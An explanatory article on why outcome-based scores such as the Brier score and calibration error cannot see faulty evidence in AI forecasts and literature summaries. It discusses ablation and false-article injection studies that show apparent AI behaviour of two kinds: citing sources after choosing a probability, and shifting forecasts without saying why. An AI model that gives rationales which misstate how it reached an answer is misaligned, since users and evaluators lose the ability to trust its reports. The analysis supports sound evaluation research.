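# How calibration and accuracy scores can hide bad evidence in AI forecasts and literature summaries

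## What gets scored in a forecast or a literature summary, and what does not

AI forecasters use large language models to estimate the probabilities of future events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates. Deep research agents plan, search and read over many steps, then write a report with citations, often a summary of the scientific literature on a question. Researchers and companies usually judge forecasters by how close their probabilities came to what happened, and research agents by how often their conclusions match an accepted answer. Both kinds of system also give sources and reasons, but the usual scores leave most of these out. A system can therefore score well while citing a paper that doesn't exist or one that its journal has withdrawn.

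### A worked forecast

Suppose someone asks an AI forecaster on 1 June whether the central bank of a mid-sized country will lower its policy rate at its meeting on 18 June. The system searches the web and answers 80%. It cites three sources: a news-agency report that the bank's governor called a cut "likely" in a May speech, a statistics-office release that puts April inflation at 2.1%, and a newspaper survey in which 14 of 16 economists expect a cut. In a short rationale, it writes that rates usually stay the same from one meeting to the next, but that inflation is near the target, the governor has signalled a cut and most economists expect one. It adds that a high inflation figure for May is the most likely reason the bank would not cut. The bank cuts the rate on 18 June.

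Real systems use a similar format. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI bots, gives its own bots the question, the rules for deciding the outcome and a summary of the news. In the prompt, it asks them for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The last line must be a probability, which Metaculus scores in the tournament.

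*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as rough probabilities. Each model returns a probability and a short rationale. The benchmark stores both but scores only the probability.

In the central-bank example, the score is calculated from two numbers, the forecast of 0.8 and the outcome, which is 1 because the cut happened. The question affects the score only by defining what counts as a 1. The score does not use the three sources or the rationale.

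This holds even for systems that keep careful track of their evidence. The agent in Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) updates a list of evidence for and against at every step, but its score depends on its final probability. Murphy tested the agent on past questions, so its searches were supposed to exclude information from after the forecast date. He used a second model to check this, and it flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results that the agent kept. The check only concerns when information appeared, so a false report from before the forecast date would pass it.

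### Brier score, calibration and discrimination

The most common score for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability for event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. The rate forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the bank had left rates alone, the forecast would have scored 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

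The error is squared so that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the true chance. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Yang and colleagues illustrate it with an event whose true chance is 60%. Alice says 60% and Bob says 100%. If each has to pick an outcome, both pick Yes, so they have the same expected accuracy of 60%. But Alice has the better expected Brier score, 0.24 compared with Bob's 0.40.

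ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with people, now reports results on the Brier Index, a scale that is easier to read. Murphy gives the formula as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, an uninformed guess scores 50, and ForecastBench also adjusts for question difficulty.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70% on many occasions, the event happens on about 70% of them. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability p̄ₖ and the share of events that happened ōₖ, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts nₖ:

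ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) |ōₖ − p̄ₖ|

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to ten events, of which six happen, and 30% to ten others, of which three happen. The gaps between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies are 0.20 and zero, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.10.

Discrimination, which forecasters also call resolution, is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. One standard formula compares the share of events that happened in each bin with the overall share ō:

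Resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N) (ōₖ − ō)²

Nine of the twenty events happened, so ō is 0.45. The observed frequency in each bin differs from ō by 0.15, so the resolution (higher is better) is 0.15², or 0.0225.

Now compare a second forecaster who knows nothing about the individual events and says 45% every time:

| Forecaster | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% on ten events, 30% on the other ten | 0.10 | 0.0225 | 0.2450 |
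| 45% on all twenty | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |

The ignorant forecaster has perfect calibration and a slightly worse Brier score. This can happen because, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973, the Brier score equals a calibration term, minus resolution, plus a term for how unpredictable the events are, which no forecaster controls. For the better-informed forecaster, that is 0.02 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.245. (Murphy's calibration term averages squared gaps and the ECE averages absolute ones, so they are different quantities, though Yang and colleagues treat them as the same.) Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that calibration can penalise useful forecasting, and the table shows a small example.

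### Accuracy and citation support in a literature summary

A literature summary usually states a conclusion without a probability, so the simplest score is answer accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. If an agent answers ten yes-or-no questions about medical treatments and nine of its conclusions match those of an expert panel, its accuracy is 90%.

The other common measure, citation support, does involve checking the sources. Graders open each cited page and check whether it contains what the sentence attributes to it. The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another system's output. Suppose the ten summaries make 200 claims with a citation, and the graders find 170 of them in the cited pages. Then 85% of the cited claims are supported. The score depends a good deal on whether uncited claims are counted too. If the summaries make another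 50 claims with no citation, 170 of all 250 claims are supported, or 68%.

### Five ways evidence can fail

An evidence-level failure is a fault in the sources or reasons behind an answer, whether or not the answer is right. The rate forecast could have had any of five such faults and still scored 0.04.

The source may not exist. Perhaps the governor gave no speech in May, and the system made up the agency report, including its headline and date. Similarly, a literature summary may cite a paper that doesn't exist, with plausible authors and a real journal.

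A real source may not support the claim. The newspaper did survey 16 economists, and 14 of them expected a cut by the end of the year, but the system changed the date to June.

The system may not have used the sources it cites. Suppose it took its 79% chance of a cut from a prediction market and attached the three sources afterwards. Each citation would be real and accurate, but none would explain the forecast. The forecast would lack citation faithfulness, which means that the system used the cited source to produce the sentence. There is already a dispute over something similar on ForecastBench, which shows forecasters the market price on many of its questions. *Not So Fast*, a critique by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated 0.994 with those prices. That correlation suggests copying, but *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent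 analysis of the benchmark's data, cautions that resemblance to a price does not show for certain how a system arrived at its number. The written rationale does not settle the question either. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's reasoning can read coherently and still not lead to its conclusion, and that this is especially hard to spot in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome yet.

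A source can also stop being valid. For example, the system might quote April inflation as 2.1% a few days after the statistics office revised it to 2.9%. In science the clearest case is retraction, when a journal withdraws a paper because readers can no longer rely on its findings. A summary that cites a retracted trial as proof that a drug works is using invalid evidence, even if it quotes the trial word for word.

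Finally, a system may count two sources as independent when one only repeats the other. Suppose the forecaster also finds a newspaper article about the governor's speech, and the reporter based the article entirely on the agency's account. The forecaster starts at even odds and thinks such a report is three times as likely to appear if a cut is coming as if it is not. One report takes the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Two independent reports would take them to 9 to 1, or 90%. Since the article adds no new evidence, the forecast should be 75%, and the extra 15 points come from counting the same account twice. The same error can occur in a literature summary when two review articles rest on a single trial.

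### Forecasts resolve and most summaries do not

On 18 June the central bank announces a decision, and anyone can compare it with the 80% forecast. Most literature summaries address questions that no announcement will settle, such as whether a daily low dose of aspirin helps healthy people over 70. A benchmark can only compare the summary with a reference answer, which people wrote after reading much the same literature. If they relied on a bad trial, the reference answer may be wrong in the same way as the summary.

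This affects how far readers can trust a good score. Bad evidence that regularly pushes a forecaster's probabilities in the wrong direction will worsen the forecaster's score over enough questions, even if no one opens a source. In a summary, bad evidence may stay hidden until someone opens the source. The difference matters less to a person who has to act before the outcome is known. On 10 June, a business deciding whether to borrow can check the forecaster's past record, but for this forecast it has only the probability, the sources and the rationale.

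### How good the systems are in late 2026

The best AI forecasters are now roughly level with the best human ones on standard questions. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, expert forecasters beat the top language model. A year later, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, still led by 0.017 Brier points, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. By July 2026, the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. It reported this in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, with the caveat that the human forecasts date from 2024.

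Metaculus has a more recent human baseline, which supports the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 margin is well within chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Most of the strongest AI forecasters are specialised systems, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind them.

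Prediction markets are harder to beat. On Prophet Arena, in results up to October 2025, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 against the market's 0.187, a tie given the margins of error. It was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.042 against 0.069. Those models are now old, and about three-quarters of the events were in sport. Using ForecastBench figures from August 2026, Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price that came with the questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. There is good evidence that AI systems match the best human forecasters, but not that they beat publicly available market prices.

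Deep research agents are harder to rank this way because few of their reports can ever be checked against an outcome. But top forecasters already use them for some of their reading. GreeneiBot2, the bot that won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, runs deep research tools from AskNews and Perplexity before it forecasts, according to its maker. If one of those tools returns a report with an invented source, the error can directly affect the bot's probability.

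## Why a score based on outcomes cannot see the evidence

An invented source can change a forecaster's score only by changing the forecaster's probability. If a bot forecasts 80% after reading an invented report, and would have forecast 80% without it, the report doesn't change the bot's Brier score. The score also stays the same if the bot chooses 80% first and then adds the report to its list of sources.

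### The same probabilities always get the same score

Like the Brier score, the ECE and resolution are calculated only from the probabilities p₁ to p_N and the outcomes o₁ to o_N. So two systems that give the same probability on every question get the same score on all of these measures, even if one read the central bank's minutes and the other made them up. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) point out that calibration depends only on forecasts and outcomes.

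A different formula doesn't help if it takes the same inputs. Paleka and colleagues discuss four measures commonly reported for AI forecasters: the Brier score, calibration, accuracy and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. They find faults in several of them. Accuracy gives forecasters no reason to state honest probabilities, as the example of Alice and Bob showed, and the Brier score gives little weight to rare events. In their example, a benchmark has 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets a Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

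The logarithmic score penalizes errors about rare events much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event has a 5% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%, the expected Brier score rises only from 0.0475 to 0.0499, while the expected logarithmic penalty rises from 0.20 to 0.35. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together. Using all three evaluates the probabilities more fully, but it still doesn't evaluate the sources.

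Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that if a forecaster's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it also shrinks to zero under every other proper score with a bounded penalty. Switching to another of these scores therefore won't expose a forecaster who became calibrated without good evidence. The proof doesn't cover the logarithmic score, whose penalty is unbounded.

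### Perfect calibration with no discrimination

Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition shows which part of a Brier score requires knowing something about the individual events. In the notation of the previous section:

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(p̄ₖ − ōₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The three terms are calibration error, resolution and the unpredictability of the events. To derive the formula, suppose all forecasts in a bin are equal. The average squared error in the bin is then the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, plus ōₖ(1 − ōₖ), the variance of the outcomes in that bin. Averaging over the bins gives the calibration term plus the average variance within bins. The total variance of the outcomes, ō(1 − ō), is the average variance within bins plus the resolution, which is the variance between bins. So the average variance within bins equals ō(1 − ō) minus the resolution,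 and substituting this gives the formula.

Anyone who always states the base rate ō, like the forecaster who said 45% every time, has perfect calibration and no resolution. Only the last term remains, so the Brier score is ō(1 − ō), which is 0.25 if half the events happen and 0.09 if one in ten does. Anyone who knows that the base rate is one in ten can therefore score 0.09 without reading any articles, though that score may look impressive on a leaderboard.

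*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the gap between calibration and accuracy with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry ones, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones, is badly calibrated but separates the two perfectly and scores 0.0625. The third forecaster is more useful than the second to someone planning around the rain.

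The same thing happens in less artificial cases. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a different one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who says 1% for every cardinal is perfectly calibrated. A more knowledgeable forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. This second forecaster has an ECE of about 0.01 instead of zero, because one in five front-runners won rather than one in ten, but has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

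The decomposition is therefore more informative than either ECE or the Brier score alone. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) used it to compare five ways of organising several calls to one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. When three copies of the model answered independently, the calibration term was 0.020 and resolution was 0.110. When the copies criticised each other's answers, the calibration term was again 0.020, but resolution fell to 0.100. This drop would be expected if debate pushes dissenting copies to agree with the others, although 100 questions are too few to be sure of so small a difference.

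But all three terms come from the same two lists of numbers. The researchers had switched off web search for this experiment, so the models could look up only the market's description and its price history. The best arrangement still scored 0.153, almost the same as the market price's 0.152. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that the system had read no news.

### Four routes to a good score without good evidence

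Stating base rates works better on real benchmarks than one might expect, because many of their questions follow templates. ForecastBench includes questions about whether a chess player's rating will rise by at least 1%, which happens about 1% of the time, and whether conflict in a region will increase tenfold, which almost never happens. Kevin Murphy tested a method that uses the past frequency for each template as the forecast, with no language model or search. It scored a Brier Index of 58.3 on the questions that ForecastBench generates from datasets, while his search agent scored 62.7.

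On questions from prediction markets, copying the price works better still. Submitting the price alone scored 81.5. Combined with the base rates, it scored 69.9 overall, and of the four AI systems that Kevin Murphy compared with this baseline, only his own did significantly better. Even his system's 2.3-point lead on the market questions could have been due to chance. A system that copies the price hasn't checked the traders' evidence, however good that evidence may be. Paleka and colleagues add that comparing such a system with the human crowd is circular, since it may be repeating the crowd's forecast.

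A developer can also recalibrate the probabilities afterwards. The usual method is Platt scaling, which replaces each probability p with

p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log odds back into a probability. The developer chooses a and b to fit past forecasts whose outcomes are known. If the system has been overconfident, a is below 1 and moves the forecasts towards 50%. If it has given Yes too high a probability on average, b is negative.

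Platt scaling can repair the probabilities while leaving the reasoning as bad as before. The forecaster in the previous section counted one report of the governor's speech twice, and so arrived at odds of 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. If it makes this mistake on every question, always starting from even odds, its log odds are always twice what they should be. Fitting Platt scaling to enough past forecasts then gives a = 0.5 and b = 0, which turns 90% into the correct 75%. The system now has perfect calibration and the best Brier score that its information allows, but its rationale still describes two independent reports where there was one.

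Replacing every forecast with the frequency observed in its bin removes the whole calibration term and leaves the sorting of events unchanged, as Foster and Hart explain. In the previous section's table, the forecaster who said 80% for ten events, of which six happened, would say 60%, and the Brier score would fall from 0.245 to 0.225. This correction requires knowing the outcomes, but Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can get the same improvement in the long run by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed the earlier times it gave that number. The practical gain depends on the model. Kevin Murphy found small improvements from Platt scaling for Kimi K2.5 and no clear one for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

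The remaining route is to run the system several times and average the answers. If K runs give probabilities p₁ to p_K with average p̄, then for any outcome o

(1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + (1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − p̄)²

The left side is the average score of the separate runs, and the last term measures how much they disagree. That term can't be negative, so the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the runs do on average. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. One run relies on a false report and gives a forecast of 70%, and another relies on a different false report and gives 30%. Their average is exactly right, even though both reports were false. If both runs had relied on the same false report, their errors would not have cancelled. Such shared errors are a real risk when every run uses the same model and search engine.

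Averaging forecasts can also hide good reasoning. Kevin Murphy describes five runs on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. One run took into account that the site used static map images, which someone would have to edit by hand, and gave 28%. The other four did not, and averaged about 64%. The combined forecast was 57%, and the name did not appear. The combined forecast scored 0.32, a little better than the typical run but far worse than the 0.08 of the run with the right reason. It is also unclear which run's explanation a user should receive with the 57%, since none of the explanations was written for that number.

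On past questions, a model may also have memorised the outcome in training.

### Becoming calibrated with no knowledge at all

The four routes all use some information, even if it is only a base rate or a price. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that calibration requires none. They treat forecasting as a game in which the forecaster states a probability of rain each day, and an opponent who wants to make the forecaster look bad chooses the weather.

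If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can keep the day dry whenever the rule gives rain a chance of 50% or more, and make it rain whenever the rule gives less. Every forecast then misses the observed frequency by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Vohra showed that the forecaster can avoid this by choosing partly at random. Whatever the sequence of weather, their randomised rule eventually brings the calibration error below any chosen level, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. This holds even if the opponent knows the rule and every past forecast, but not the next random draw. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report that for known rules of this kind the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T forecasts, so four times as many forecasts halve it.

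Foster and Vohra later gave a short proof, which runs roughly as follows. The forecaster may use only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. If the opponent must reveal their strategy, including any randomising, before the forecaster chooses one, the forecaster can compute the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed value. This keeps the expected calibration error below about 1/k. The minimax theorem applies because one side's loss is the other's gain, so it makes no difference who has to reveal a strategy first. The forecaster must therefore also have a randomised strategy that does as well without knowing the opponent's. By making k large, the forecaster can make the error as small as desired.

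The theorem doesn't guarantee resolution. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated but gets a Brier score of 0.25, when a perfect score of 0 was possible. A forecaster who wants the guarantee also has to follow the rule and ignore any pattern in the weather, which is why Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should test expertise with the Brier score and not with calibration alone. I know of no AI forecaster that works this way, so I don't mean the theorem as a criticism of any of them.

 

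What it does limit is how much a low ECE can prove.

Stricter tests of a single forecaster, such as checking calibration separately on days that follow rain or on any other subset of days, have a similar problem. Foster and Vohra describe a result by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and that a truthful forecaster would very probably pass. For any such test, someone with no knowledge can find a randomised strategy that is just as likely to pass, whatever the outcomes.

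Comparing forecasters with each other is more promising. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test called cross-calibration, which checks how often the event happened for each combination of forecasts. On days when the informed rain forecaster says 100% and the ignorant one says 50%, it always rains, so the ignorant one fails. The test reveals who lacks information, but not whether the informed forecaster's stated sources are genuine.

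### Does bad evidence eventually worsen the score?

False evidence leads to wrong probabilities, and wrong probabilities lead to worse scores, so one might expect a long enough record to expose a system that relies on false evidence. One can calculate how much worse the scores get.

The calculation starts from the expected score given in the previous section, for a forecaster who says p when the true chance is q. It comes from weighting the two possible scores, (p − 1)² and p², by their probabilities:

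q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Bad evidence affects only the first term. If it moves a forecast 0.2 away from the true chance, it adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected penalty.

ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks. If bad evidence shifts 5% of the forecasts on one such set by 0.2, the mean Brier score worsens by 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the mean is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009, which is more than four times the change caused by the bad evidence.

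A paired comparison, which scores two versions of the system on the same questions, is better at detecting the damage. It removes the effect of differences in question difficulty, which accounted for 62% of the variation in scores in Kevin Murphy's experiments. If the two versions differ only on the 25 affected questions, and the events in those questions have near-even odds, the standard error falls to about 0.002. The damage is then about one standard error, which is still too small to detect reliably. Reliable detection would take about 4,000 questions. The comparison also requires a version of the system without the bad evidence, which an evaluator with only a leaderboard doesn't have.

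The table shows how this changes with the number of affected questions and the size of the shift. The last two columns give the damage as a multiple of the standard error, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance.

| Affected questions out of 500 | Shift | Rise in mean Brier score | Unpaired | Paired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
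| 100 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 250 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Real comparisons are usually harder than this, because two different systems disagree on nearly every question. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that detecting a difference of 0.02 between a system and the market takes about 350 questions. The number of questions grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 0.002 would take about 35,000.

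Questions also share causes. Paleka and colleagues consider a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. The presidential election affects most of them, so a forecaster who assumes that one candidate will win has roughly an even chance of an excellent score. An evaluator therefore learns less from 500 such questions than from 500 independent ones, and the system at the top of a leaderboard may be there because it guessed one event correctly.

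Bad evidence can improve a score. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and an overcautious system would forecast 60%. If an invented opinion poll raises its forecast to 80%, its expected Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16. If the system attaches its sources after choosing a probability, their quality has no effect on the score, however many questions it answers.

The objection holds when bad evidence moves many forecasts a long way, in directions that neither recalibration nor averaging corrects, and when the questions resolve. A system that believed false reports on half its questions would soon score worse. Evaluators can also make the test more demanding by giving every system the market price and scoring only its improvement on that price, as Paleka and colleagues propose. A system that only copies the price then gets no credit. One that kept beating the price would have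 to be getting useful information from somewhere, though not necessarily from the sources it cites. So far this is mostly hypothetical, since Dominus found no ForecastBench entry that reliably beat the price.

### Do accurate forecasts need good reasons?

There is a serious argument that the reasons behind a forecast don't matter as long as the probabilities are good. Foster and Hart consider a person who always takes the best action for the probability they hear. They prove that if the forecasts are calibrated, this person could not have done better in the long run by consistently choosing some other action whenever they heard a given forecast. This holds for any user whose possible gains and losses are bounded. By this argument, a business that only needs to decide whether to borrow could ignore the rationale.

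But the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose it rains every other day and the forecast is 50% every morning. Someone who always takes an umbrella may have no regret in this sense, but still carries it on every dry day. The guarantee also concerns a long run of forecasts, while the business has one decision to make, perhaps about a kind of event that the system has rarely forecast. Whether a good record carries over to that decision depends on how the system produced it. A system that copies market prices has nothing to copy when an event has no market, and one that states base rates will go wrong when the rates change. Both could have the same score today as a system that weighs the news properly. Forecasts can therefore be accurate without good reasons, but the reasons help a user judge where the accuracy will continue.

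An experiment with news articles shows how much can differ beneath a stable average. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six categories. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all of them now old. Each model answered every question twice, once without any news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question's creation date. Averaged over the four models, the accuracy was:

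| Category | Without news | With news | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |
| All questions | 63.7% | 62.2% | −1.5 |

The news seems to have helped with finance and sports and hurt with technology and entertainment, although the bottom row shows hardly any difference. The evidence for any single category is weak, because 25 questions is a small sample and the news did not affect all the models in the same way. In entertainment, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% while GPT-5 rose from 52% to 56%.

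The average Brier score also barely moved, from 0.285 to 0.280, but those figures are less trustworthy. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news but had a Brier score of 0.40 on them. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.34. The model probably sometimes stated its confidence in a No answer, which the scoring treated as the probability of Yes.

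The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered No with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the obstacles to such a policy. After reading headlines that described an increase to 150% as likely, it switched to Yes with 65% confidence, and was wrong. Another question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opened applications in March, and correctly answered Yes. The search results were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, so with news the model treated the question as one about registration for the truck show and answered No.

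In both cases the articles were real but did not support the model's conclusion. The tariff mistake raised the Brier score on that question from about 0.02 to 0.42, which adds less than 0.003 to the mean score over 150 questions. A user who asked these models only about technology and entertainment would have noticed the problem much sooner, because adding news cut the models' average accuracy on those topics from 65.5% to 53.5%.

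## Removing or adding a source to test whether a forecast's stated reasons are the real ones

Karkar and Chopra compared forecasts made with and without news. Other researchers change one article at a time, either removing a source (evidence ablation) or adding a false or altered one (evidence injection). They then compare the change in the probability with the change in the written reasons, a comparison that outcome scores don't provide.

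In the central-bank example, suppose someone deletes the survey of 16 economists and the forecast falls from 80% to 65%. The survey evidently mattered, so the rationale should change too. If it stays the same, it can't explain the fall. If the forecast instead stays at 80%, even though the survey was the main reason given for it, then either the survey had little influence or another source contains the same information.

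### Removing one article

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues applied both methods to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model trained to forecast, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). The model's questions call for a short answer rather than Yes or No, such as the name of the court that will hold a rapper's first hearing. Given a few news articles in the prompt, the model writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer and the probability that the answer is correct.

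For each of 354 questions, the researchers ran the model three times with the full prompt and three times with one article removed, then averaged the probabilities in each set. The difference between the two averages is the article's effect on the forecast.

Its effect on the reasoning is harder to measure, because the model words its reasoning differently on every run. The researchers therefore used the ordinary variation between runs as a noise floor:

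Reasoning change = S(full, full) − S(full, removed)

S is the average similarity of two texts, calculated from the words they share and their sequences of characters. Suppose the texts written from the full prompt have a similarity of 0.50 to each other and 0.42 to the texts written without the article. The reasoning change is the difference, 0.08, so removing the article changed the text more than re-running the model did. A result of zero or less counts as no change.

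Across 1,303 pairs of a question and a removed article, the correlation between the effect on the probability and the effect on the reasoning was only 0.215. Removing the article moved the probability by more than 5 points in 460 pairs, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning did not change.

The 23% could be much too high, because probabilities also vary from run to run. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran a forecaster of similar size twice on the same questions and found that its probabilities moved by 6 points on average with nothing removed. The models and procedures differ, but as a rough calculation, suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 6.6 points. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard deviation of 6.6 × √(2/3), or 5.4 points. Chance alone would move 35% of the pairs by more than 5 points, the same share that Sarfati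 and colleagues observed (460 of 1,303).

The articles clearly affect this model's answers. It was right 86% to 94% of the time when they contained the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they did not. But some of the 460 shifts were probably accidental, which would inflate the number of silent cases. If an article has no effect, the measured change in reasoning should fall below zero about half the time, so 214 accidental shifts could account for all 107 silent cases.

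Text similarity also has faults that could make the 23% too low. The researchers renumbered the remaining articles after removing one, so a sentence about article 4 might become a sentence about article 3. This counts as a small change in the reasoning even if the argument is the same. Conversely, two texts can share nearly all their words but have different conclusions about whether a cut is likely.

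Each probability also refers to the answer the model gave on that run. If removing an article made the model switch from one court to another with the same confidence, the measured effect on the forecast would be zero.

Even a perfect measurement would show only how the model responds to its sources. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026), which tests models by deleting evidence from questions about scientific documents, cautions that such tests do not directly verify a model's internal reasoning.

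### Adding a false article

Sarfati and colleagues ran the injection test on 489 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a misleading article for each question, then judged whether the forecaster had mentioned the article and whether the forecaster had accepted it.

| What the forecaster did | Share of questions |
| --- | --- |
| Adopted the false article and cited it | 81.2% |
| Adopted it without mentioning it | 2.5% |
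| Mentioned it but did not adopt it | 14.7% |
| Neither mentioned nor adopted it | 1.6% |

The forecaster did not question the false article, but it usually named the article in its reasoning, so someone reading these forecasts could have found it.

The rates of silent cases in the removal and injection tests have different denominators, so Sarfati and colleagues warn against concluding from them that the model hides genuine evidence more often than false evidence. The 23% from the removal test is a share of the removals that moved the forecast by more than 5 points. The same 107 silent cases are only 8% of all 1,303 removals. The 12 silent injections are 2.5% of all questions, or 2.9% of the 409 on which the model adopted the false article.

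The two tests also define silence differently. In the removal test, it means that the text changed no more than it does between ordinary runs. In the injection test, it means that none of three runs mentioned the article, so a model that mentioned it even once did not count as silent. Counting each run separately raises the silent share to 3.8%. The articles also differ, since a false one usually contradicts the rest of the news and is hard to leave unmentioned, whereas a genuine one may repeat what the others report.

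Articles written by a language model may also be unusually persuasive to another one. In Lu and Zhang's experiments, a model rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and fabricated articles averaged 5.8 while genuine ones averaged 3.4, probably because the fabricated ones were written to fit the question. A clumsier human forgery might have less effect. The apparent publisher made almost no difference, as forecasts moved by about 21 points whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website.

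### Better calibration, same reasons

The forecaster was also overconfident. Its 93% forecasts were right 70% of the time, and its 75% forecasts were right 44% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues corrected this without changing the model.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The researchers trained one to predict whether the model's final answer would be correct. The probe combines the activations from the whole text into one set of numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

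On 302 test questions, with ten runs each, the probe's probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Discrimination was the same for both, with a randomly chosen correct answer having a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 76% of the time.

A developer could therefore halve the calibration error by showing users the probe's number instead of the model's own. As with Platt scaling, the written reasons would not change. Platt scaling might work just as well, since discrimination didn't improve. In a mathematics test by the same researchers, recalibrating one model's stated confidence gave an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

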